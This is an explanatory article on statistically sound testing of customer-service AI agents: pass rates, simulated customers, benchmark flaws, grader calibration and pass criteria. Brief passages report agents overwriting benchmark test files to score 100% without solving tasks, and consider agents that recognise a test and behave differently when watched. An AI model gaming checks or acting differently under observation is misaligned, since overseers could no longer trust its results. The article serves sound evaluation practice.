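The opposite measure is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends it where customers expect the same behaviour every time. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs is 0.9⁸, or 43%. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code for business software, reports the share of tasks solved in all five runs. It leaves out pass@k because repeated attempts don't match how people would use the agents.

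If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 (the chance that it solves a task on all eight runs) is 43%. If it always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 rises to 90%. Any other mix of success rates with that average gives a pass^8 between 43% and 90%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none.

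These patterns call for different repairs. If the agent always mishandles engraved items that arrive broken, the integrator can send those cases to an employee. If it mishandles one request in ten at random, the integrator can't tell in advance which requests to send. The number of wrong decisions next month is the same in both cases, though, because each customer asks once and the average determines the total. So pass^k helps diagnose the agent's failures, but 43% is not the share of customers the shop will serve correctly.

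Even capable models often pass a task on one run and fail it on another. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. One set of tasks simulated customer service for an airline. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs passed. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. Consistency was low across the models, including the newest. Results varied even when the researchers turned off the random choice of words, which they did where a model allowed it. The causes included rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely at all on a harder set of general tasks.

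### Stopping early with AgentAssay

*AgentAssay*, which Varun Pratap Bhardwaj released in March 2026, accounts for uncertainty by calculating a Wilson interval for the agent's pass rate in each scenario. The agent passes a scenario if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The gate deploys the agent if it passes every scenario, blocks it if it fails any, and otherwise sends it to a person for review. A person also reviews an agent whose tests left too much unexplored, for instance because no test triggered the tool that hands a conversation to staff. Under the interval rule, the Langfuse result would have led to a manual review instead of a block.

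It takes many tests to show whether an agent meets a required pass rate. In Bhardwaj's example, the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its tests. The lower end of the confidence interval is 79% after 50 tests and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. At that pass rate, the agent needs about 200 tests to meet the requirement.

To reduce the number of test runs, *AgentAssay* uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the agent's true pass rate is the required 90% or that it is only 80%. A running score starts at zero. Each pass changes it by ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failure by ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.693. The agent is approved if the score falls to −2.25 or below and blocked if it rises to +2.89 or above. With these limits, the risk of blocking an agent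 whose true rate is 90% is about 5%, and the risk of approving one whose true rate is 80% is about 10%. From a score of zero, 20 passes in a row lead to approval and five failures in a row lead to a block. One failure offsets about six passes.

This also means testing until an answer appears, but it isn't the same as rerunning until a pass. The score keeps every earlier failure, and Wald set the limits to allow for looking after each test. By the formula in the paper, the procedure needs about 54 tests on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half of what a fixed test with the same risks needs. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from the formula.)

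Bhardwaj reports larger savings from experiments, but they are weaker evidence. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average instead of a fixed 100, a saving of 78%. Every run in that experiment passed, so the test always reached approval in the fewest possible runs. No agent had got worse, so the experiment can't show that the method catches one that has. Stopping after 22 clean runs also leaves more uncertainty, with an upper limit of 13% on the failure rate, compared with 3% after 100 clean runs.

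Two other figures need similar care. One is the 86% "detection power" of a method that compares fingerprints, which are summaries of an agent's tool use, output length, cost and so on. This measures how often the method noticed a change in behaviour, which may not be a change for the worse. The other is a 100% saving, which comes from analysing records of old runs without making new ones. Bhardwaj concedes that nobody can tell whether a new version is worse without running it. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation when the paper came out.

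The shop may not need the savings. A fixed set of 100 runs cost 29 cents on average in these experiments, which used short exchanges. Longer conversations would cost more, but a small firm's main expense is probably the hours people spend writing scenarios and checking the marks.

### Rare, costly errors

A pass rate counts all failures equally, so the agent with the better rate can be the more expensive one. Suppose one refund agent fails 4% of conversations, always with a muddled explanation that costs the shop about $2 of an employee's time. Another fails 1%, always by paying $200 to someone who isn't entitled to it. The second has the better pass rate, 99% against 96%, but over a thousand conversations its failures cost the shop $2,000, compared with $80 for the first.

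A small test is also likely to miss rare errors. If the agent makes a wrongful payment in one conversation in 200, there is a 78% chance that 50 test conversations will contain none. At 50 requests a day, the shop would make a wrongful payment about every four days.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%. On the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, although the most recent models broke far fewer rules overall.

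The shop can do something similar by giving wrongful payments their own tests and pass mark. Those tests should concentrate on customers who have no right to a refund, because that is where the error can happen. The report should list the results separately, because otherwise the overall pass rate would depend on how many difficult customers the integrator chose to include in the tests.

### Fifty tests that count as five

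All the formulas above assume independent tests. An integrator might write five scenarios and have a language model produce ten versions of each, with new names, products and prices. If the agent handles one version of a late return correctly, it will probably handle the other nine too.

If the agent always passes or fails all ten versions of a scenario together, the suite effectively contains five tests, and a run with no failures leaves an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate instead of 5.8%. Usually the effective number of tests is somewhere between five and 50. Statisticians estimate it as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of tests, *m* is the number of versions of each scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 50 tests are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

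Repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent samples. For this reason, *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, gives agents three attempts at each task but calculates its confidence intervals from the task averages. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that come in related groups. With few questions, even the standard correction for grouping gave intervals that missed the true value too often, and only a Bayesian model of the groups worked at every sample size they tried.

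Tests can also be related, less obviously, because they run at the same time. Anthropic has noticed, without measuring it formally, that agents' pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. Fifty conversations run in the same ten minutes all share the same conditions.

### What to do with 50 tests

A firm that can run only 50 tests should first reduce what those tests have to prove. The shop's 30-day limit only requires comparing two dates, so the refund tool's code can enforce it, as it does the $200 cap. Nobody then needs 2,995 conversations to show that the agent obeys the limit. The tests should cover judgments that code can't make, such as whether a customer's story about a cracked dish is believable.

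The 50 scenarios should differ from one another, and the shop's inbox is a better source for them than a template. Anthropic calls 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures "a great start", and advises including cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. That advice is for developing an agent, when changes tend to have effects large enough for a small suite to detect, so it doesn't imply that 50 tests are enough to prove an agent is ready.

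Running 50 scenarios once each gives a better estimate of overall performance than running ten scenarios five times each. The variance of the average is *B*/*s* + *W*/*t*, where *B* is the variance between scenarios, *W* is the variance between runs of the same scenario, *s* is the number of scenarios and *t* is the total number of runs. With *t* fixed at 50, only adding scenarios reduces *B*/*s*. If the agent passes 90% of runs and *B* equals *W*, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for ten scenarios run five times and about 4 for 50 scenarios run once. A few dangerous scenarios may still be worth repeating, because one pass is weak evidence that an unstable agent will pass again.

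The shop and the integrator should write down the pass mark and the rule on reruns before anyone sees a result. The report should give counts and an interval for each kind of test. For example, it should say "48 of 50, so probably between 87% and 99%" rather than just "96%", which leaves out the number of tests and the uncertainty.

They also shouldn't use such a suite to judge small improvements. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs of an entire benchmark for each agent, and a gain of one point takes 36. If the score moves from 46 to 47 after an integrator rewords a prompt, that is almost no evidence that the new prompt is better.

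Finally, the shop can set the agent's permissions according to the worst result the tests have not ruled out. Suppose 25 of the 50 test customers had no right to a refund and the agent paid none of them. The upper limit on its rate of wrongful payments is 11%. If the agent gets five such requests a day, it could make about four wrongful payments a week. With a $200 cap on each refund, the shop could lose up to $800 a week, which a firm of 40 people would notice. A $50 cap would reduce that to at most $200, which the shop might accept for a few weeks while it gathers better evidence from live use.

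## Simulated customers and automated graders

The calculations in the previous section assume that the test customers resemble real ones and that the grades are correct. Both assumptions need checking, because in many simulated tests one language model plays the customer and another does some of the grading.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose the integrator wants to know what the kitchenware shop's agent does when a customer changes her story. Before the test, someone writes a short file called a scenario. In this one, the customer paid $60 for a chopping board engraved with her family's name, and it arrived undamaged 12 days ago. She doesn't like it and wants a refund. If the agent refuses because the board is engraved, she will claim that it arrived cracked.

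The file also contains the correct ending. The shop has decided that an employee should handle such cases, so the agent should pay nothing, leave the customer's record alone and hand over the conversation. The test then runs as follows:

1. The test program creates a fresh database containing the customer and her order. It connects the agent to mock tools, which accept the same requests as the real ones but act only on this database. The mock refund tool adds a line to a table, and no money moves.
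2. The simulated user receives the customer's half of the scenario. It doesn't get the returns policy or the correct ending. The agent gets nothing from the file, so it has no way of knowing what the customer plans to say next.
3. The simulated user asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, finds that the board is engraved and refuses. The simulated user then claims that the board was cracked, and the agent can pay, refuse again or hand over. The program relays messages until the simulated user ends the conversation or the two reach a limit, say 20 messages.
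4. The program compares the database with the correct ending. A $60 refund fails the test, and so does a missing handover, however polite the agent was.
5. A model grader reads the transcript and marks what the database can't show, such as whether the agent gave the right reason for its first refusal.

The agent passes if it passes both checks. The program keeps the transcript so that a person can find out why a test failed.

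Much of the research on simulated customers uses τ-bench, a public benchmark built in a similar way. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). The agent succeeds at a task only if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain any information the customer needed. A program checks the replies by searching for particular text strings.

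### Where scenarios come from

The shop's inbox is the most realistic source, but it omits customers who gave up without writing and problems with products the shop began selling last week. An old email thread also records what an employee did, which may not have been right.

Replaying an old conversation also has the same drawback as any fixed script, because the agent may not reply as the employee did. Microsoft's *Common evaluation approaches* describes a partial fix, in which the agent gets the original conversation up to a certain point and writes only the next reply. This shows where the agent departs from the original, but not how the customer would have reacted. A simulated user can react, so the integrator might take the facts of a case from an old email and let a model play the customer.

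The client's returns policy is a more systematic source of scenarios. The integrator can write one for each rule and exception, plus cases just inside and just outside each limit, such as returns on day 30 and day 31. But a test suite written from the policy will miss whatever the policy doesn't mention, such as a customer returning a wedding present who has no order number and may not want to ask the giver for it.

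The quickest way to write tests is to have a language model generate them from the agent's instructions and documents. Microsoft's *Create or modify a test set to evaluate your agent* recommends this for testing how an agent uses the knowledge it has, but warns that it "isn't good for testing for information gaps". For example, if the integrator forgot to tell the agent about an exception for broken goods, the model is unlikely to write a test for it.

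### What the platforms supply

The big platforms offer the quickest method at the click of a button. Salesforce's platform for building agents, Agentforce, includes Testing Center. Salesforce's *Auto-Generate Agent Test Cases from Agentforce Data Libraries* (2025) demonstrates the tool with a hotel's list of frequently asked questions about check-in times, pets and safes. Testing Center takes both the test questions and the expected answers from that list. The agent answers from the same list, and it passes every test in the demonstration.

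A hotel can use such a test to check whether its agent finds the right passage and relays it accurately, but not whether the list is correct or covers what guests ask.

Salesforce's Testing Center originally tested one message and one reply at a time. *AI Agents Are Advancing Rapidly… Is Your Testing Strategy Keeping Up?* (Salesforce, 2026) announces tests of whole conversations, with preset personas such as "frustrated customer" and "non-native English speaker". The software plays the chosen persona over several turns and scores how well the agent resolved the original request. A firm can also set its release software to block an agent until it passes the tests.

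Salesforce's *Is Your Agent Production-Ready?* explains that Testing Center uses code to check whether the agent chose the right topic and action and how long it took. A language model judges the quality and accuracy of the agent's replies and checks them for invented facts and bias. Code can also check the details of an action, according to Salesforce's *Add Custom Evaluation Criteria to a Test Case*. The shop would need this, because an agent that correctly chooses the refund tool could still enter $160 for a $60 chopping board.

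An integrator can add its own model graders by writing instructions in ordinary language. Salesforce's *Create Custom Scorers for Agent Testing* gives the example of a grader that detects customers who gave up before the agent solved their problem. For the refund agent, this would usefully supplement a check of the database, because a customer who is entitled to a refund and leaves in frustration may not come back, even though her leaving costs the shop nothing that day.

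Microsoft's Copilot Studio has similar tools. It can write ten questions from the agent's description and instructions, or a larger set from the agent's documents, up to 100 tests in all. An integrator can also import tests from a spreadsheet or, once the agent is live, build them from real users' questions. Microsoft cautions that the evaluation measures correctness and performance, so an agent could pass every test and still give an inappropriate answer.

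Speechify, a voice technology company, offers three types of test for its agents. In the simplest, the agent receives one message and a model judges whether the reply meets a written criterion. Speechify's *Testing agents* warns that these tests don't exercise the agent's tools or its reasoning over several turns. Inogic, a Copilot Studio integrator, similarly warns in *Copilot Studio Agent Evaluation* that a completely broken workflow can pass if the tests check only single replies when the task takes a whole conversation.

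According to Salesforce's *Trust Your Agents*, test runs use the same paid credits as real conversations and can change customer records. Salesforce therefore tells users to run tests only in a sandbox, a separate copy of the live system. An integrator who tests on the live system could issue refunds to actual customers.

### The same mistake three times

Generated tests are most dangerous when the agent, the test and the grader share an error. Suppose the shop once accepted returns for 60 days, and the integrator loads the old policy into the agent's documents by mistake. The agent will refund a customer on day 45. A test generator that reads the same document writes a question about a return on day 45, with "yes" as the expected answer. The agent also answers "yes", so the grader records a pass. More tests of this kind would raise the shop's confidence without revealing the mistake.

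The agent and the grader can also share an error that doesn't come from any document. If both run on the same language model, and that model tends to read "within 30 days of delivery" as 30 days from the order, the grader may well approve the agent's wrong refusals. A grader that runs on another lab's model might make the same mistake, but the integrator would have a chance of catching the error.

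To use a different model on purpose, the integrator has to know which one does the grading. Neither Salesforce nor Microsoft names the grading model in its introduction to these tests. Microsoft's *Grader* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the default grading model for a separate developer testing tool, and developers can choose another.

Salesforce seems to have been more careful with an agent for its own customers. Stauber, a senior director at the company, describes a suite of several hundred invented questions that represent its customers' most common problems. Support engineers and product experts helped define what a good answer to each question must contain, and a model graded the agent's answers against those criteria. The model could still misapply the criteria, but a mistake in the agent's documents would not automatically become the expected answer.

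The kitchenware shop can copy this on a small scale. The head of customer service could write the correct ending for 50 scenarios from experience, without opening the agent's documents, which might take an afternoon. Any difference between those endings and the generated ones is worth discussing before testing begins.

### Simulated customers compared with people

Seshadri and colleagues (2026) and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, each replaced τ-bench's simulated user with people. In both studies, participants read a customer's instructions and played that customer in a chat with the agent. The researchers kept the agent the same throughout.

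| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 40 in each of nine groups (22 in one), from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451, mostly English speakers in the United States |
| Tasks | 18 retail tasks, four per person | 165 retail and airline tasks, each played by three people |
| Agent's model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Agent's success with simulated users | 50%, because of how the researchers chose the tasks | Up to 77.8%, depending on the simulator |
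| Agent's success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |

Zhou and colleagues tried 31 language models as the simulated user. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, by as much as 14 percentage points. The typical gap is smaller. A score based on 165 conversations can be several points too high by chance, and the highest of 31 scores probably is. The finding that most general-purpose models raise the agent's success rate is more reliable, and the transcripts suggest a reason for it.

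People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1%. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of turns and people in 15%. Simulated customers also tended to give their details up front. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated customer opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real customer gives a first name and asks for help with a return. People were also more likely to blame the agent when unhappy. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for agents. The refund agent would get harder messages from its first morning, such as "pan broken" with no other details.

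A more capable model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into a 0–100 index. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, ahead of GPT-5.1 with 73.5. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people or play roles scored between 47 and 67. The agent succeeded less often with these four simulators than with people, apparently because the simulators were bad at following the customer's instructions.

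Seshadri and colleagues found smaller average differences. They ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each success level, from zero to five successful runs. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, and the rate with US participants was within five points of that.

Larger errors in both directions partly cancel out in the average. The agent succeeded with 31% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, but with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded three times in five. Across the six levels of simulated success, the gap between simulated and human success rates averaged 15 points.

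Some of that pattern would appear even if simulated users behaved exactly like people. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row (0.7⁵), so a few of the "0%" tasks probably scored 0% by chance. Results on such tasks tend to move back toward the middle when the tasks are repeated. Five runs per task and three tasks per level are too few to separate this effect from a real difference between people and models.

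The differences between groups are harder to dismiss, because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, though the AAVE group at that age had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance. A shop that tests only with simulated users wouldn't find out that its agent serves some customers worse than others.

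The choice of simulator also affects the score. The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An integrator could raise the refund agent's result by a similar amount just by updating the simulated user. The release report should therefore name the simulator, and a comparison of two versions of the agent should use the same simulator for both.

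The evidence is mixed on whether better instructions make simulated users more realistic. Seshadri and colleagues told simulated users to be less polite, which narrowed the gap for some of the groups they had represented worst. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on their findings and tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and success rates with simulated users moved further from those with real people. Salesforce's "frustrated customer" may be realistic, but a firm would need to compare it with real frustrated customers to find out.

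The human figures in both studies are also less reliable than they look, because the participants were role-playing with nothing at stake. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, against 40% with simulated users. Some of those people may have misread their instructions, whereas a real customer with a cracked dish has no instructions to misread. But real customers do forget details and misunderstand questions, and a good agent has to handle that. The success rate with customers could therefore be above or below the rate with participants.

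### An agent that did nothing

The test environment can be wrong even when the simulated customer is realistic. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses and took no action. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

This happened because in 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Only 6% of the retail tasks had this flaw. A few other tasks could be passed by an agent that copied the entire database into its reply, because the program only checked whether the reply contained the right text.

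The shop's suite could easily have the same problem. If 25 of its 50 test customers have no right to a refund and the program checks only whether money moved correctly, a silent agent scores 50%, and so does an agent that refunds everyone. Before testing the real agent, the integrator should run both of these through the suite, which takes a few minutes. Any test that either one passes needs a further condition, for example that the agent looked up the order and told the customer why it was refusing. In the chopping-board scenario, the required handover is that further condition.

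τ-bench was not unusual. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill in question or couldn't pass with it, and seven had unreliable marking. In one, agents could overwrite the files that held the tests and score 100% without solving anything. In another, websites had changed since the researchers built the tests, and a good agent's score on that part came out 28 points too low.

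Professional researchers built these benchmarks and published them for others to inspect. An integrator's private suite gets much less scrutiny, so it probably has at least as many faults. Zhu and colleagues offer a checklist, and several of its items suit a small firm:

- Clear all data from the previous test before starting the next. Otherwise a refund from test 12 may still be in the database when test 13 begins.
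- Write a script that performs the correct actions for each scenario. If the script fails the test, the test is broken.
- Keep the expected results where the agent's tools can't reach them.
- Look closely at odd results, such as an agent that fails the easy scenarios and passes the hard ones.

A mock tool may also behave differently from the real one. The mock refund tool probably accepts every valid request immediately. A real payment provider sometimes takes 30 seconds or reports an error after sending the money, and an agent that tries again could refund the customer twice. The integrator can program the mock tool to fail in these ways, but only if someone thinks of them.

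### Checking the database and reading the transcript

For the refund agent, a check of the database is the best evidence about money. A well-written apology can't change the result, and the same final state always gets the same mark. But the check needs a complete description of success. If the shop would accept either a refund or a replacement dish, a test that expects a refund will fail an agent that sends the replacement. The check should also confirm that unrelated records haven't changed, in case the agent issues the correct refund but also edits another customer's address.

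The state in which an agent leaves the database has little to do with how customers rate the agent. Zhou and colleagues asked participants after each conversation whether the agent had succeeded. 67% of participants said yes when τ-bench's automatic check of the database had passed the conversation, and 71% said yes when it had failed it. Ratings of efficiency and overall quality were almost the same in the two groups.

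Zhou and colleagues treat this disagreement as a weakness of the automatic check, which is only partly right for an agent that pays out money. Some of the disagreement surely comes from faults in τ-bench and from endings that its designers didn't anticipate. But participants couldn't see the database, and a customer will be delighted to receive a refund she isn't entitled to. The shop should use her satisfaction to assess the conversation, but not in the hard block on wrongful payments.

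A model grader can judge tone and explanations at a much lower cost than a person, but it may accept the agent's account of what happened without evidence. If the agent writes that it has issued a refund, a grader that reads only the messages can't check whether it did, so the integrator should include the record of tool use in the transcript.

Model graders also differ from people in consistent ways. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations that people had rated. Its ratings were higher than people's on whether the agent seemed human, by 55% of the scale, and also higher on whether the customer would use the agent again. They were slightly lower on whether the agent had completed the task. Across the 16 models in the paper's main results, the average rating was between 22% and 38% of the scale away from the human one. An integrator therefore can't test a grader on one quality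 and assume that it works for the others.

Salesforce suggests a pass rate close to 100% for checks done by code and perhaps 70% to 85% for those judged by a model. The lower range might allow for mistakes by the grader or for bad replies by the agent. If the replies are bad, a 70% pass rate could mean that fifteen of the shop's fifty daily customers get one. A firm that knew how often its grader was wrong could set a stricter pass mark without blocking good agents.

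### Calibrating a grader

To calibrate a model grader, the integrator compares its marks with the correct labels on a set of conversations. Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?* describes the two measures the Copilot Studio team uses for this. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad replies that the grader flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good replies that it accepts.

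A poor grader can still have a high overall agreement rate. If 90% of the shop's test conversations are good, a grader that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time. It passes every good conversation (a TNR of 100%) but catches none of the bad ones (a TPR of zero).

Suppose a more realistic grader catches 40% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. An agent that fails 10% of the time will appear to fail 4.9% of the time: 4% from the bad conversations the grader catches and 0.9% from the good ones it flags. The shop's report will show a pass rate of 95%, and the gate will open for an agent whose true rate is 90%. The grader also makes changes look smaller. If the next version fails 20% of the time, its reported pass rate drops only to 91%.

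If the integrator knows the two rates, it can work backwards from the share of conversations flagged, *f*:

true failure rate = (*f* − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.049 − 0.01) / 0.39, which is 10%. The correction works for an average over many conversations, but it can't show which approved conversations were bad.

The TPR is hard to measure because bad conversations are scarce. A random sample of 100 conversations from this agent would contain about ten bad ones. If the grader caught four of them, its TPR could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%, a range so wide that it is almost useless. If the grader caught 20 out of 50 bad conversations, the range would narrow to between 28% and 54%. The corrected failure rate would then be between 7% and 14%, before allowing for the other uncertainties.

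Microsoft creates additional bad examples by generating good replies to a set of questions and damaging some of them in a particular way. The team records each change, so it knows the correct grade in advance. The shop's integrator could take 50 good transcripts and change the reason for a refusal, or insert a promise of a refund that the agent never issued. Microsoft's article doesn't include its graders' results, so a buyer can't tell how good the graders are.

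Artificial faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so a TPR measured on them is best read as an upper estimate. The integrator should add every real failure it finds to the artificial ones.

People have to label the natural conversations, and should do so without seeing the grader's marks. It helps to have two people label the same conversations, because where they disagree, the written criteria are often unclear, and changing the grader won't fix that. The integrator can use half of the labelled set to improve the grader's instructions, but must measure the two rates on the other half, since instructions adjusted to fit certain examples will do well on those examples.

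A grader's calibration also goes out of date. Salesforce's *Considerations for the Testing API* warns that results sometimes change because the company has improved its testing service, so an agent could fail with the same replies that passed earlier. The remedy is to keep the labelled set and run the grader on it before each important release. If its marks have changed, the integrator knows not to blame the agent.

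The integrator can use the same labelled set to check whether a grader favours agents built on a related model. The set would need conversations from agents on two different models, with human marks for both. If the grader accepts more of the bad replies from the related model, its scores aren't a fair basis for choosing the shop's model. This matters most when a lab offers a new model and the integrator is choosing between it and a competitor's.

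### If the agent can tell it is a test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as with customers. A language model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully than usual, or take risks because nothing seems to be at stake. The shop's results would then describe only how the agent behaves in tests.

Simulated tests contain plenty of clues that they are tests. Both studies found that simulated customers are unusually polite and organised, and a hastily built database may give them all the same placeholder name and address, such as Jane Doe at 123 Main Street. Neither study set out to measure whether the agents noticed. The integrator can remove the obvious clues by using plausible names, realistic order histories and messages copied from real customers with the personal details changed.

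A better check is to compare how the agent behaves in tests and in shadow runs on real traffic. If it proposes refunds to 60% of real customers but paid them to only 40% of comparable customers in testing, something is wrong with the tests. The agent might have recognised that it was being tested, or the scenarios might be unrealistic. The shop would want to hold the release in either case.

### Why simulate at all

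Before launch, an agent has no real conversations to learn from, and letting it practise on customers would expose them to its mistakes. An integrator can have a simulated customer demand a $200 refund for an order that never existed, and repeat the demand as often as needed, including after every change to the agent. Human volunteers would not tolerate that much repetition. Microsoft notes that privacy rules or company policy prevent many agent builders from seeing real conversations anyway.

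Zhou and colleagues also suggest keeping simulation. They would run simulated tests widely and then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area of the agent's work.

This is practical for a small firm. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations, so 50 would take about eight hours in total, or under an hour each for ten people. Friends and relatives who have never worked at the shop would make better customers than its employees, who are convenient but know the returns policy and the product names. They should type on their phones, and nobody should tell them to be polite.

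Comparing fifty conversations with people to fifty with a simulated user would often fail to show a difference in pass rate as large as 14 points, so the transcripts matter more than the pass rates. For example, a person might send a photo of the wrong dish, answer a question with "?" and then get a refund meant for someone else. A simulated user would probably never produce that scenario, and the integrator can add it to the test suite.

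## Who writes the pass criteria

A simulated customer and a grader can produce a score, but someone has to decide what earns a mark and what score is enough. If the integrator tells the kitchenware shop that its refund agent needs 95% to go live, that threshold depends on four choices: which scenarios count, what is correct in each one, how much failure is tolerable, and who may waive a failure.

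### Four choices behind one pass mark

No single party knows enough to make all four choices well. The outside body in the table could be a testing company, a certifier or a regulator.

| Choice | Vendor | Integrator | Client's staff | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which scenarios count | Knows how agents fail at many clients, but not who writes to this shop | Knows the agent's tools and weak points, but sees only the emails the shop shares | Know the customers, but not how agents tend to fail | Knows common attacks and faults, but not the shop |
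| What is correct | Knows whether a tool ran, but not whether it should have | Knows the written policy, but not the exceptions staff make | Know both, but may disagree with one another | Knows what the law requires, but not what the shop has promised |
| How much failure is tolerable | Knows what other agents score, but not what a mistake costs here | Knows what it can deliver for the fee, but not what the shop can afford to lose | Know what mistakes cost, but may misread a test score | Knows the harm to the public, but not the shop's finances |
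| Who may waive a failure | Knows whether a fix is coming, but not whether the shop can wait | Knows the cause, but has a deadline to meet | Know whether they can live with the failure, but not always why it happened | Has no launch date to protect, but knows only what others show it |

The choice of scenarios can determine the result before the agent runs. If the agent handles 40 of 50 refund conversations correctly, it scores 80%. If the test also includes 50 simple questions about delivery times and the agent answers them all correctly, it scores 90%.

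Deciding what is correct takes knowledge that may not be written down. The shop's policy excludes engraved items from refunds, but its staff might always refund a customer when the engraver has misspelled a name. An integrator working only from the policy would mark the agent correct for refusing that refund.

The tolerable failure rate depends on what failures cost, so the shop should set it. A vendor's figures for other clients only suggest what is achievable. Whoever sets the threshold can also easily choose one that the agent has already passed, like the 80% target in Maiorano's study for a system that was scoring at least 92%.

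The rule that firms probably write down least often is who can waive a failure. Gearset, whose software moves changes between Salesforce environments, shows a warning when an agent's tests fail and lets the user decide whether to promote the change anyway. In a course on coding agents, Anthropic recommends that the team that owns a change to the agent's configuration approve it. This is reasonable inside one company, where that team also deals with the consequences, but when an integrator waives a failure, its client has to deal with them.

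### What vendors and integrators advise

Salesforce tells each company to set its own baseline, starting with how accurately a person does the same task. On another page, it writes that "No one can define 'good' better than the people building the agent". Both can be true when a company builds its own agent, but the people building the shop's agent work for the integrator and have never handled a refund.

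*AI agent release criteria*, a guide from Rasa, which makes software for building agents, says the domain owner should write the pass criteria before seeing the agent's results. The domain owner is the person who understands the consequences of a wrong outcome. If someone changes a threshold after a failure, Rasa treats the change as a new product decision that belongs in the release record.

Rasa gives a hypothetical example of a travel assistant that completes 45 of 50 tasks. In the five failures, the assistant times out twice, cites the wrong policy twice, and once never establishes who the customer is. Despite the 90% completion rate, Rasa would hold back the part of the service that depends on identifying the customer. The team could call the identity failure "out of scope" only if the live product also made that part of the service unavailable.

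Some integrators offer to agree on pass thresholds with the client at the start of a project. Pedowitz Group's *How Do You Test Agents Before Deployment?* promises to define "explicit go/no-go numbers" with the client and have subject experts score transcripts. AgentX's *Evaluation is the gate. Not a checkbox* promises that the client's team will set the thresholds during scoping. AgentX's sample report for an invoice-processing agent requires 99% accuracy on the total amount but only 90% on item descriptions, and includes signature lines for named people at both companies. The agent in the report passes overall, but employees take over the kinds of invoice on which it scored below 85%.

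In the sample paperwork, the client's finance chief approves the test set on 8 April, the day after the evaluation of 5 to 7 April ended. The client and the dates are presumably invented, but a real client who approved a test set after the results were in would lose most of the benefit of setting criteria early.

These pages are advice and sales material, and they don't show how often clients choose their own thresholds. A shop owner who has never bought an agent may well respond to "What pass rate do you need?" by asking what is normal, and the integrator's answer then becomes the client's threshold.

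### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often don't know what they want before they see results, though setting criteria in advance assumes that they do. The study's nine participants had built software on language models. Each thought aloud while using a tool called EvalGen for up to 40 minutes.

Participants had to write checks for a model that picked up to three well-known names out of each of 100 tweets and described them. EvalGen suggested criteria, which participants could edit, and wrote several versions of a check for each criterion. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their marks.

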